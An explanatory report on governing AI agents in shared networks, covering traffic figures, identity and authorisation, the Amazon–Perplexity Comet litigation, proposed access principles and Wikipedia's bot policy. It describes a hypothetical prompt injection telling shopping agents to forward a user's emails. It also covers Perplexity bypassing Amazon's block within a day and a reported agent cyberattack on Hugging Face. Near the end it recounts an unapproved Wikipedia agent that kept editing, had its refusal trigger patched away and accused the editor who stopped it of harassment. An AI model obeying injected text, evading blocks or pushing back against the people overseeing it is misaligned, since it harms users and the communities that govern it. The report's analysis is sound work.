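# Governing what AI agents may do in shared networks of people, organisations and systems

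## What does it mean for an AI agent to take part in a shared network?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot only produces text in answer to a question, but an agent built on the same model may search for a product, compare prices, fill in an order form and send an email, working out most of those steps as it goes. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, separates agents from older automation by this ability to work out steps while running. A scheduled script runs steps a programmer has already written, so an observer could mostly list in advance what it was able to do. Nobody can write that list for an agent that picks its tools and its next step as it runs, which is a good part of why agents are hard to govern.

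(The line isn't sharp. Some products sold as agents push a model through a fixed sequence of steps, and those behave much more like scripts.)

The word "agent" also has an older meaning in law, where it refers to someone with authority to act for another, the principal, and to bind that principal to a contract. Tang and Saadé warn against mixing the two meanings, since engineers don't give software legal powers by calling it an agent. But the term "principal" has carried over to AI, where it means the person or organisation an AI agent acts for.

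An agent takes part in a shared network when its actions reach systems or people outside its principal's sole control. On a shop's public website, for example, anyone can open the product pages, but the shop sets conditions for logging in and paying. A person and an agent may also share a single visit. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare, gives the example of a shopper who browses the site themselves and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. Cloudflare's network stands between visitors and more than 20% of web domains.

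Inside a company, an agent usually arrives through an employee's account, and the worry is more about how much the agent can reach than about who gets in. Cloudflare's staff use agents on internal systems. *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, by Jones, Samborski and Liao, lists a platform for that work and a control called WriteGuard, which restricts risky operations by agents and so lowers the chance of unwanted changes.

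A forum or a volunteer project is different again, because an agent there uses up other people's attention. Jones and colleagues also mention software that analyses, categorises and routes the reports people file about Astro, an open-source tool for building websites. The software saves the maintainers work, but the people filing reports didn't choose it, and whether they mind depends on customs that no access-control system records.

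### How much agent traffic there is

Most automated visitors to websites aren't agents, so figures for "agent traffic" are easy to misread. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, uses that term for Cloudflare's 2026 figure for non-human traffic, which is more than 50%. The figure covers bots of every kind, including search crawlers and programs that collect text for training AI models. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) also confuses the two, as its 57.4% is the share of traffic from bots. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had announced the milestone on X.

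The better numbers on agents themselves come from firms that sell bot detection. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) says agent traffic grew 7,851% during 2025, or roughly eightyfold, from almost nothing. In December 2025 agents still made up only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN observed, compared with 74% for training crawlers, according to PPC Land.

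Agent traffic kept growing through 2026. In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) described agents as the fastest-growing part of the automated traffic on the company's network. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that DataDome, another detection firm, measured a 41.5% rise in agent traffic in the third quarter. Much of the traffic now comes from consumer products. Muse, Meta's personal agent, sent 59% of the agent requests HUMAN saw in October, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026).

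These agents mostly browse. About 85% of the agent requests that the security firm HUMAN saw in October went to product and search pages, and only a small share went to checkout (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). But *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that more than 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, had met agents at logins, registrations, checkouts or similar points between July and September. The two findings are compatible because HUMAN's figure is a share of requests and Arkose's is a share of businesses.

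More people may well be willing to delegate tasks to AI agents than currently do so. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite, 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category, but this figure doesn't measure actual purchases. The traffic figures are also limited, because each vendor sees only its customers' sites and misses any agent that passes for a person.

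### A printer, a budget and Alice

For example, a user might ask an agent to buy one printer for at most $300 and email a summary of the purchase to Alice, a contact the user has named. The user must approve the text before the agent sends it.

Even this leaves questions open. Does the $300 include delivery and tax? If a $240 printer comes with a monthly ink subscription, has the agent bought one thing or started a series of purchases? If the agent corrects a price in the summary after the user approves it, does the approval still hold? A human assistant would settle most of these questions by knowing the user or by asking. The agent has the instruction, whatever its provider has stored about the user, and the web pages it is viewing.

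Six kinds of party have a hand in the errand or feel its effects.

| Party | In the printer errand | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the underlying AI model | How the model tends to behave, and the terms on which others may use it |
| Agent provider | The company offering the agent to the user | The agent's tools, default settings, approval screens and records |
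| User | The person who wants the printer | The goal, the budget, the accounts the agent can use, and approval of the email |
| Platform | Whoever runs the shop's website, and whoever runs the email service | Entry, accounts, and which operations the system will perform |
| Counterparty | The seller, and Alice | Whether to deal with the agent, and on what terms |
| Bystander | A colleague whose home address sits in the user's mailbox | Almost nothing |

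One company can fill several of these roles. A shop that sells from its own site is both platform and counterparty, while on a marketplace these are separate parties. The user here is also the principal, but an employee who sends an agent to buy office equipment is normally acting for the employer, so the employer is the principal.

A single visit may involve more parties than the site's owner can see. Lee and Becker (2026), in *Your site, your rules*, point out that, increasingly, the company that built an agent is not the one running it. They note that a site owner might trust the payments company Stripe without trusting everyone who has used its tools in a weekend project. Cloudflare, in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), explains that the site's owner sees an intermediary but not the user behind it. So the user knows the budget and the provider knows which model is running,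 but the seller may know neither when deciding whether to ship a printer.

### Entry, identity, authority, responsibility

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Communication Networks*, a proposal for networks that recognise agents explicitly, observe that the source and destination of a message don't reveal which agent is acting, for whom, or under what authority. For the printer errand there are four things to settle:

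- May the agent enter the shop's site at all?
- As whom does it enter?
- With what authority does it act?
- Who answers for the effects?

Whether an agent is admitted, whose agent it is, what it has authority to do and who is responsible for the results are separate questions, but people often take an answer to one as an answer to the rest. A shop may know exactly whose agent is visiting and still refuse it access. It may also let an anonymous agent read product pages but require a name at checkout. An agent whose identity is well established may have no authority to spend $400. And an agent that was admitted, identified and within its budget may still order a printer that doesn't work with the user's computer, leaving somebody to bear the cost of the return.

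In computer security, *authentication* means checking that an agent or person is who it claims to be, and *authorisation* means deciding what it may then do. An agent can present a *credential* for either purpose. A credential is data, such as a digitally signed token, that shows the agent's identity or the authority it has received. Li and colleagues give the example of a personal agent asking a cloud service for private records. The service needs to distinguish between the user, an agent the user has delegated to, and an untrusted program imitating that agent.

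*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports imitation in both directions. At one marketplace, bots testing stolen login details made 414,210 visits while posing as an AI agent. Elsewhere, a genuine agent posed as an ordinary desktop browser. Any program can put an agent's name in its requests, so the name is weak evidence of who sent them. For this reason, some operators now sign their agents' requests cryptographically, a method Cloudflare describes in *The age of agents*.

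The oldest advice on authority is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Cloudflare recommends "only the access they need" for human teammates and agents alike. For the printer errand, the agent would get a payment method that works once and fails above $300, and permission to send one message to Alice. Logging the agent into the user's shopping account and mailbox is more convenient and lets it complete the errand, but it also lets the agent buy ten printers and read six years of correspondence.

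That surplus matters because of *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. The attack works because the user's request and the contents of a product page both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks one as a command and the other as information. Suppose a dishonest seller hides a line in a printer's description telling shopping agents to forward the customer's latest emails to an outside address. An agent that tries to comply would still pass authentication, because it is the right agent, working for the right user, with valid credentials. The user's emails are protected if the agent has no permission to read the mailbox.

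### Limits inside the model and limits outside it

A developer can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions, respect budgets and refuse illegal requests. These limits depend on the model's own tendencies, but systems outside the model can also impose limits. For example, a payment service can reject any charge above $300, regardless of how the model interprets the user's wishes. A shop can require an identity check before granting access, and a separate program can inspect each action before it takes effect.

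In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term *agent infrastructure* for "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare it to HTTPS, the protocol that protects the connection between a browser and a website and that web commerce relies on. Some of this infrastructure would be new, and some would extend existing systems. For example, a protocol could tie an agent to its user by building on OpenID, which people already use to log in to one site with an account from another.

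They assign it three functions. The first is attribution, which means linking the printer order to a particular agent and its user. The second is shaping interactions, for instance by giving the agent a standard way to show the seller that it may spend up to $300. The third is detecting and remedying harmful actions, which might mean noticing a duplicate printer order and reversing it.

The seller can't rely only on the developer having trained the model well. Chan and colleagues argue that training gives a counterparty no assurance that a human will be held accountable when a user tells an agent to do something illegal. Even if the model never misbehaved of its own accord, the seller still wouldn't know whether the person behind the order owns the card, or whom to pursue if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. Changing the model can't give the seller this information, because it concerns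 people and institutions.

The seller also usually can't tell which model it is dealing with. Lagonsin reported that 97.7% of *legitimate* agent sessions in Arkose's data for the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified identity. A developer's safety record is of little use to a shop that can't establish whether a visitor is running that developer's model, an altered copy of it, or a password-guessing script that uses its name.

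Training does fail. Hadfield and colleagues cite a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. That attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, but they worry about attacks that won't be traced to anyone, because whoever deployed the agent has hidden their involvement or because the agent has no human principal. Anyone harmed would then have no recourse. As of August 2026, they judged that standards for identifying and controlling agents were still at an early stage of development.

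Agents still need training, because an outside limit works only where somebody can state the rule and some system can apply it. For example, identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to apply evenly, so Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers might start by training agents to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human has explicitly authorised them. The printer errand has similar gaps. A payment cap will stop a $310 order, but it won't stop the agent from picking a bad printer at $290 or writing Alice a summary that leaves out the ink subscription. In those cases, the user depends on the model's judgement and on reading the summary before approving it.

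## May a website or platform refuse an agent that its user has chosen?

In the United States, a website or platform may usually refuse an agent that its user has chosen. A shop, for example, can turn away an agent even when the user has an account there and has asked the agent to buy something. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want this to change, but they agree that platforms now have "practically unlimited discretion to block agent access". It is harder for a platform to enforce the refusal, or to find someone to sue if the agent gets in anyway.

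### From a notice on the gate to a lawsuit

The mildest way for a website to refuse an agent is robots.txt, a text file that lists the automated visitors the site doesn't want and the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. Most scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) respect the file, according to Pattison and colleagues, but early AI agents such as PerplexityBot didn't.

In November 2025 Amazon added rules to its robots.txt file against two OpenAI programs. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for OpenAI's search engine, and ChatGPT-User fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Amazon had already blocked the crawler that collects OpenAI's training text, as Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) notes. The new rules came closer to refusing software that acts for a particular person. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure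 rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding. An agent that works through the user's own browser normally won't read the file, because browsers don't.

Bot detection can keep a program out. The site, or a firm working for it, looks for signs that separate software from people, such as the *user-agent string* (a line of text that a browser or program sends to identify itself), the reputation of the internet address, and a rate of clicking that no human could sustain. Those signs exposed most scrapers, but they're much weaker against an agent operating a browser in which the user has already logged in, because nearly everything the site can measure then belongs to the user. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which users give agents their login cookies, other tools solve the puzzles meant to stop bots, and people soon find a way around each new defence.

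A platform can make the refusal part of its contract with users through its terms of service. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* all restrict automated access in theirs. A platform can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, and Nikita Bier, an executive at X, has threatened to ban users who experiment with agents of this kind. It can also sue. The data firm hiQ Labs won a well-known appeal over copying public LinkedIn profiles. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts that the trial court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction ordering hiQ to stop. Terms don't physically block anybody, and they bind only those who agreed to them, which a visitor who never logs in may not have done.

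Computer-access law reaches people who agreed to nothing. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out what a company must prove under the part that matters here:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer
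- without authorisation, or beyond it
- and so obtained information
- from a "protected computer", which covers practically any web server
- causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year

Courts have been narrowing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they are allowed to access. The hiQ appeal placed publicly available pages outside the Act. So the CFAA does little to help a shop stop an agent from reading product pages, and helps most where an account or checkout requires a login.

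A platform could also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with someone's movable property, here its servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court used it to stop an auction aggregator whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a man who had emailed tens of thousands of Intel employees won because he hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's servers. One agent buying one printer won't impair a platform's servers either. To show harm, a platform would probably have to add up the traffic of all of a provider's users, and even then Pattison and colleagues consider such suits rare and difficult.

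### Comet in Amazon's store

The leading case on agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Like Google Chrome, Comet runs on the user's machine. It includes an optional agent, which the courts call the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's password-protected account.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not permit Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to send a user-agent string showing when Comet's Assistant was active. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

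PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of what followed, from its complaint. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. In September, Amazon twice told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that Comet did not have permission to be there.

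In a formal letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) argued that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity itself broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. According to FindLaw, Perplexity replied that Amazon cared less about security than about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, a claim Amazon disputed.

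Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out while the case went on. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. She thought Amazon was likely to win because the Assistant had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. Pattison and colleagues read the order as the beginnings of a rule that an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the platform.

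The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and the hold lasted through the appeal. Outside groups then filed briefs to advise the court. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute joined, supported Perplexity, as did a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Mozilla. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed, which suggests that many businesses expect to face the same problem.

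### Why the court held that the user had "accessed" Amazon

On 4 August 2026 a panel of three judges threw out the injunction. They thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all, so they did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary.

This depended on how the product works. When a user tells the Assistant to look for a printer on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse the images and send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's machine then sends the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers do much of the processing but never exchange messages with Amazon's.

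Perplexity based its defence on that arrangement. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) summarises its arguments that no Perplexity computer had accessed Amazon's systems and that any intent to enter the protected areas belonged to the user who gave the instruction.

The judges largely agreed. Following *Van Buren*, they took access to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so either the user or Perplexity must have entered Amazon's servers. The judges reasoned that Perplexity didn't enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.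 The user had therefore entered them.

An earlier decision of the same court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), looked much worse for Perplexity. Power had used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have willingly shared their login details, and that continuing to use that access after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the CFAA, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. If Amazon is in Facebook's position and Perplexity is in Power's, the March injunction seems to follow.

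The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* in two ways. That case was mostly about authorisation, and the judges had simply assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The panel also compared the Assistant with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which had escaped liability because it only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant clearly does more than that, but in both cases the maker's servers didn't communicate with the platform's, which was what mattered to the panel.

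*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law, and it still poses a legal risk to agents built differently. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and logged in from there, the user would give the same instruction and Amazon would receive the same printer order, but Perplexity might well count as the one who accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both therefore advise developers to keep the user's device as the point of contact. It's odd that the legal result can depend on which machine sends the request, when neither the shopper nor the shop would notice any difference in the purchase. This happens because a law about computer break-ins is being applied to a dispute about delegation.

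The judges had another reason to read the statute narrowly, the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. If using the Assistant without Amazon's permission were unauthorised access, shoppers who switched it on might be committing or assisting a crime, and the panel doubted that Congress had intended that. EFF especially welcomed this part of the ruling, saying that large companies often use the CFAA to bully the makers of helpful tools.

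The claim under California's CDAFA failed in the same way. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, but a claim under it also depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

The panel was also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. It considered the risk that the Assistant might miss the best price or product too abstract, and thought customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it, not Amazon. It found the evidence on cybersecurity limited. On the public interest, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

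### What Amazon can still do

The ruling stops Amazon, for now, from using two anti-hacking laws against the company that makes the Assistant, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to let the Assistant in. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and expressly left tort claims undecided. It judged only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. The answer could be different for an agent that was more independent, or one over which its maker had more control. Federal courts outside the western states don't have to follow the decision.

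A footnote preserves Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service, but those terms bind customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue users if Perplexity is not liable. Few shops want to sue their own customers. To sue Perplexity for breach of contract, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms. Otherwise, it would need a related claim, such as that Perplexity wrongly led customers to break them.

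Goldman also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to quickly buy scarce tickets, and helped them avoid blocks by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, it is unclear whether RMG also accessed Ticketmaster or only the brokers did. Perhaps Amazon should win too, but under other laws. Or perhaps a provider that helps enough becomes the legally relevant actor. Courts would then have to decide product by product how much help is enough, which Goldman expects to be expensive and inconsistent.

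Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September 2026.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove that, there might be legal consequences, because the panel limited its holding to "the record before us", which was largely about which computers communicated with which. The case is pending, and no court has decided the contract claims.

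Meanwhile, Amazon resumed blocking agents on the evening of 20 September, when it began turning away Muse after Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store got a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. How Muse logs in could matter in court, because if it does so from Meta's servers, its position is closer to Power's than to Perplexity's. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block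 Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has merit because Muse, like a delivery app, is a business that builds a service on top of other businesses. But a Muse user could say that they are the restaurant's customer and have sent somebody to collect dinner. The underlying disagreement is whether an agent counts as another company or as the customer's own means of shopping. The Ninth Circuit answered that question only for the purposes of one verb in one statute.

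### Three principles for letting agents in

Pattison and colleagues, whose paper came out shortly before the August ruling, want legislators and regulators to answer that question directly. They propose three principles.

Under the principle of *delegation*, a user who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent. The argument is that the agent needs no right of its own. A relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't speak exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the relative blocks the patient. Similarly, an agent that acts within its instructions and the limits that would bind the user only exercises access the user already has. On this view, whether a customer uses an agent should matter no more to a site than which browser they use.

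One objection is that services often forbid customers to share an account with another person, so they should also be able to forbid sharing it with software. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend who borrows a subscription gets something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent gets no private benefit and was never a potential customer. This is true of the software, but less clearly of the company behind it. Perplexity and Meta compete for the shopper's attention, and Amazon complained in its letter that Perplexity's terms let it collect a great deal of customer data. Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent gathering training data for its maker has exceeded its instructions and so lost its claim to entry. That seems right in principle, but the shop can't observe what the provider does with a screenshot after receiving it.

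For transparency, platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and whoever they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent could show that someone has authorised it without naming that person. Whether a network can check such statements is a separate technical problem.

*Proportional restriction* means that platforms may limit agents only in response to concrete risks. Pattison and colleagues borrow a test from constitutional law: the restriction must serve its aim, no milder measure could achieve that aim, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. Good reasons for a restriction include preventing fraud, limiting server costs and protecting the privacy of third parties. A platform may also keep certain spaces for humans, such as a support group, but would have to justify this case by case. Locking in customers' data and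 favouring the platform's own agent are bad reasons.

Perplexity's Comet breaks the second principle by failing to identify itself, and Amazon's blanket refusal would probably break the third. Each company also has a reason not to comply first. An agent that identifies itself to a shop with a blanket ban only makes itself easier to block, and a shop that admits agents while they still disguise themselves can't tell them from scrapers. The three principles therefore look much more workable if the law imposes them together than if companies adopt them voluntarily, one at a time.

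### The platforms' case against them

Platforms have a serious security argument for refusing agents, because an agent may hold a customer's password and be hijacked through prompt injection. Pattison and colleagues would let a platform act on such risks before any harm occurs, provided it has evidence about that type of agent, such as results from tests in which researchers attack it. But this may permit more blocking than they seem to want. Prompt injection affects agents in general, so a platform could probably produce credible evidence against nearly all of them. The main limit on blocking would then be the requirement to use milder measures where these are good enough. A shop might let agents compare printers but require customers to confirm purchases themselves. Someone would have to decide whether such a measure is good enough, and nobody currently has that role.

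Server load is easier to deal with, because a site can slow down or charge heavy visitors without banning all agents. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. That is hearsay, but it's plausible, because an agent can open dozens of pages to choose one printer. They also cite an estimate that training scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025. Platforms may worry that scrapers will pose as shopping agents to get the same access, and here the principles depend heavily on identification working.

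The paper seems weakest to an outsider on advertising, because nobody sees the adverts on a page when software reads it. Pattison and colleagues respond that users may already install ad blockers, and that an agent which skips adverts does the same thing. They also find the complaint unconvincing when it comes from large platforms that have long presented publishers' material as their own product. But although the law lets users run ad blockers, a site may still refuse to show its articles to anyone using one, and many do. The comparison therefore supports a user's freedom to try using an agent, but not a right to have the site admit it.

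In the longer run, Pattison and colleagues expect publishers to have other sources of money. Publishers already sell licences to AI companies, and an agent could make tiny payments for single articles without interrupting its user each time. That might work well in a few years, but an independent publisher whose advertising income falls next spring can't wait for it. Pattison and colleagues say such a publisher could restrict agents on grounds of cost. Amazon would find that argument harder to make, because it also sells the goods.

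The last objection is that platforms built and own their systems, so they may choose whom to deal with. American competition law mostly supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that a firm generally has no duty to help its rivals. Pattison and colleagues don't dispute the precedent but ask for new law. They argue that the law protects other tools that stand between a user and a site, such as screen readers for blind people. They also argue that platforms which call themselves neutral marketplaces to avoid liability shouldn't dictate how customers reach them. This second argument has some force against Amazon's marketplace but very little against a shop selling its own printers, because the shop never claimed to be neutral.

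If the delegation principle holds for shops, it's hard to limit the principle to shops. Companies that store business customers' records have also begun to block outside agents from accessing those records, and Pattison and colleagues accept that the same reasoning applies. A firm may have far more at stake in its own sales data than a shopper has in buying a printer.

Without new legislation, the best hope for challenging a platform's interference with agents is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, which can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A platform that advertises full access while secretly slowing down its customers' agents might be deceiving them. A deception claim would do little about an open refusal like Amazon's popup, which tells the customer plainly what is happening.

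### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), would go further. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, and the Senate received the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It has no legal force unless enacted. If Congress does not pass it before the present term ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

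The draft's central provision is a right to delegate, which would let users have an agent of their choice act for them on the platforms it covers. This is close to the first of Pattison and colleagues' principles, as they note. It would also settle the question that the Ninth Circuit avoided. The August ruling protects Perplexity only from a particular claim and leaves Amazon free to block its agent. A right to delegate would give the user grounds to challenge the block itself.

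The bill also provides for a separate interface for agents. An agent like the Assistant now looks at screenshots of pages designed for people and works out where to click. With an interface designed for software, it could send the shop a structured request (this printer, this address, at most $300), and the shop could recognise the sender, measure the load and limit which operations are available. This would benefit both platforms and users, but the benefit to users depends on which operations the interface supports. If an agent can use it to search but not to return a faulty printer, the user will want the agent to go back to the ordinary website.

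With an interface like this, a provider's servers might connect directly to the platform's, which is the arrangement that the Ninth Circuit left open to challenge under the CFAA. Without a legal right of access, an agent using the interface could be at greater legal risk than one clicking through pages on the user's laptop.

The bill would apply only to platforms above a threshold of 50 million users. Amazon is well above it, but a specialist printer shop with its own website would remain free to refuse agents. The threshold partly answers the objection about ownership, since it limits the bill to companies that customers can't easily avoid and spares small sites the cost of building a second means of access. But the bill would not help users when a small shop or volunteer forum refuses their agents.

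In return for access, the agent would have duties, and the bill provides for registration with the FTC. Registration addresses Amazon's complaint that Comet and Muse don't identify themselves. A shop could use the register to check that a provider exists and has accepted certain obligations, but it would need some technical proof that the program at its checkout belongs to that provider.

The bill does not settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a covered platform has to admit an agent, and the agent orders ten printers instead of one. The platform could not refuse the agent, the user asked for only one printer, and the agent's provider may say that its software followed the instructions as it interpreted them. Existing contract and negligence law would still determine who bears the loss, and that law is unsettled for agents.

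## How do online communities decide what agents may do among people?

Online communities mostly govern agents through rules that their own members write and enforce. Commercial platforms have a legal right to refuse an agent, but volunteer projects rarely sue anyone. Their members mainly want to protect their time and their trust in each other, so the rules cover how an agent behaves as well as whether it is admitted. The English-language Wikipedia has an unusually detailed procedure, which its volunteers wrote for *bots*, programs that edit pages automatically, before agents built on language models became a concern.

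### Wikipedia's licence for bots

Wikipedia's bot policy, in its May 2024 text, treats bots more strictly than people because they can edit much faster, get less scrutiny per edit, and can cause severe disruption if they malfunction. Apart from small tests and work on the operator's own pages, a bot needs approval before it edits, and the approval covers only the task in the request. Suppose an editor wants a bot to replace a template that the community has agreed to retire:

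1. The operator, who should already be an experienced editor in good standing, creates a separate account with a name that shows it is automated. The account's user page identifies the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request stating exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and at what rate, with links to discussions showing that editors want the task done.
3. Other editors comment and ask questions. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has approved, usually authorises a short trial.
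4. The bot runs slowly enough for people to check its edits. The operator reviews them and repairs any mistakes.
5. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and the account gets a "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits, by default, from the list of recent changes.

An approved bot normally makes at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit permission to go faster. Any administrator can block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. The operator can choose to add an off switch, such as a wiki page that other editors can change and that the bot checks before acting. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits, and must repair any damage and answer questions promptly and politely. The operator shouldn't use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot.

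All this assumes that a trial is good evidence of what the bot will do later. If a bot replaces one template correctly on fifty pages, it will probably do so on the next five thousand. Fifty good edits by an AI agent are weaker evidence, because the next article may need a different kind of judgement. Wikipedia's bot policy already bars unsupervised bots from most changes that depend on context, including even spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee every case where a "correction" would be wrong. One exception is reverting vandalism, where the community can accept a certain rate of false positives in advance. That exception looks like the most natural precedent if Wikipedia ever approves language-model agents for more than mechanical work.

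### The agents that arrived without asking

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and running on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent act autonomously. It also posted a statement taking responsibility for the accuracy of its contributions. Wikipedia's bot policy assigns that responsibility to a human operator, but nobody had applied to be the operator of this account.

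An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety refusal in Claude. The agent went silent, and another editor blocked the account. Several days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator, possibly breaking Wikipedia's rule against revealing editors' identities. Someone tried the string again, but it no longer worked. One of the editors searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent then posted a complaint accusing that editor of harassment, after which it lost access to its talk page too.

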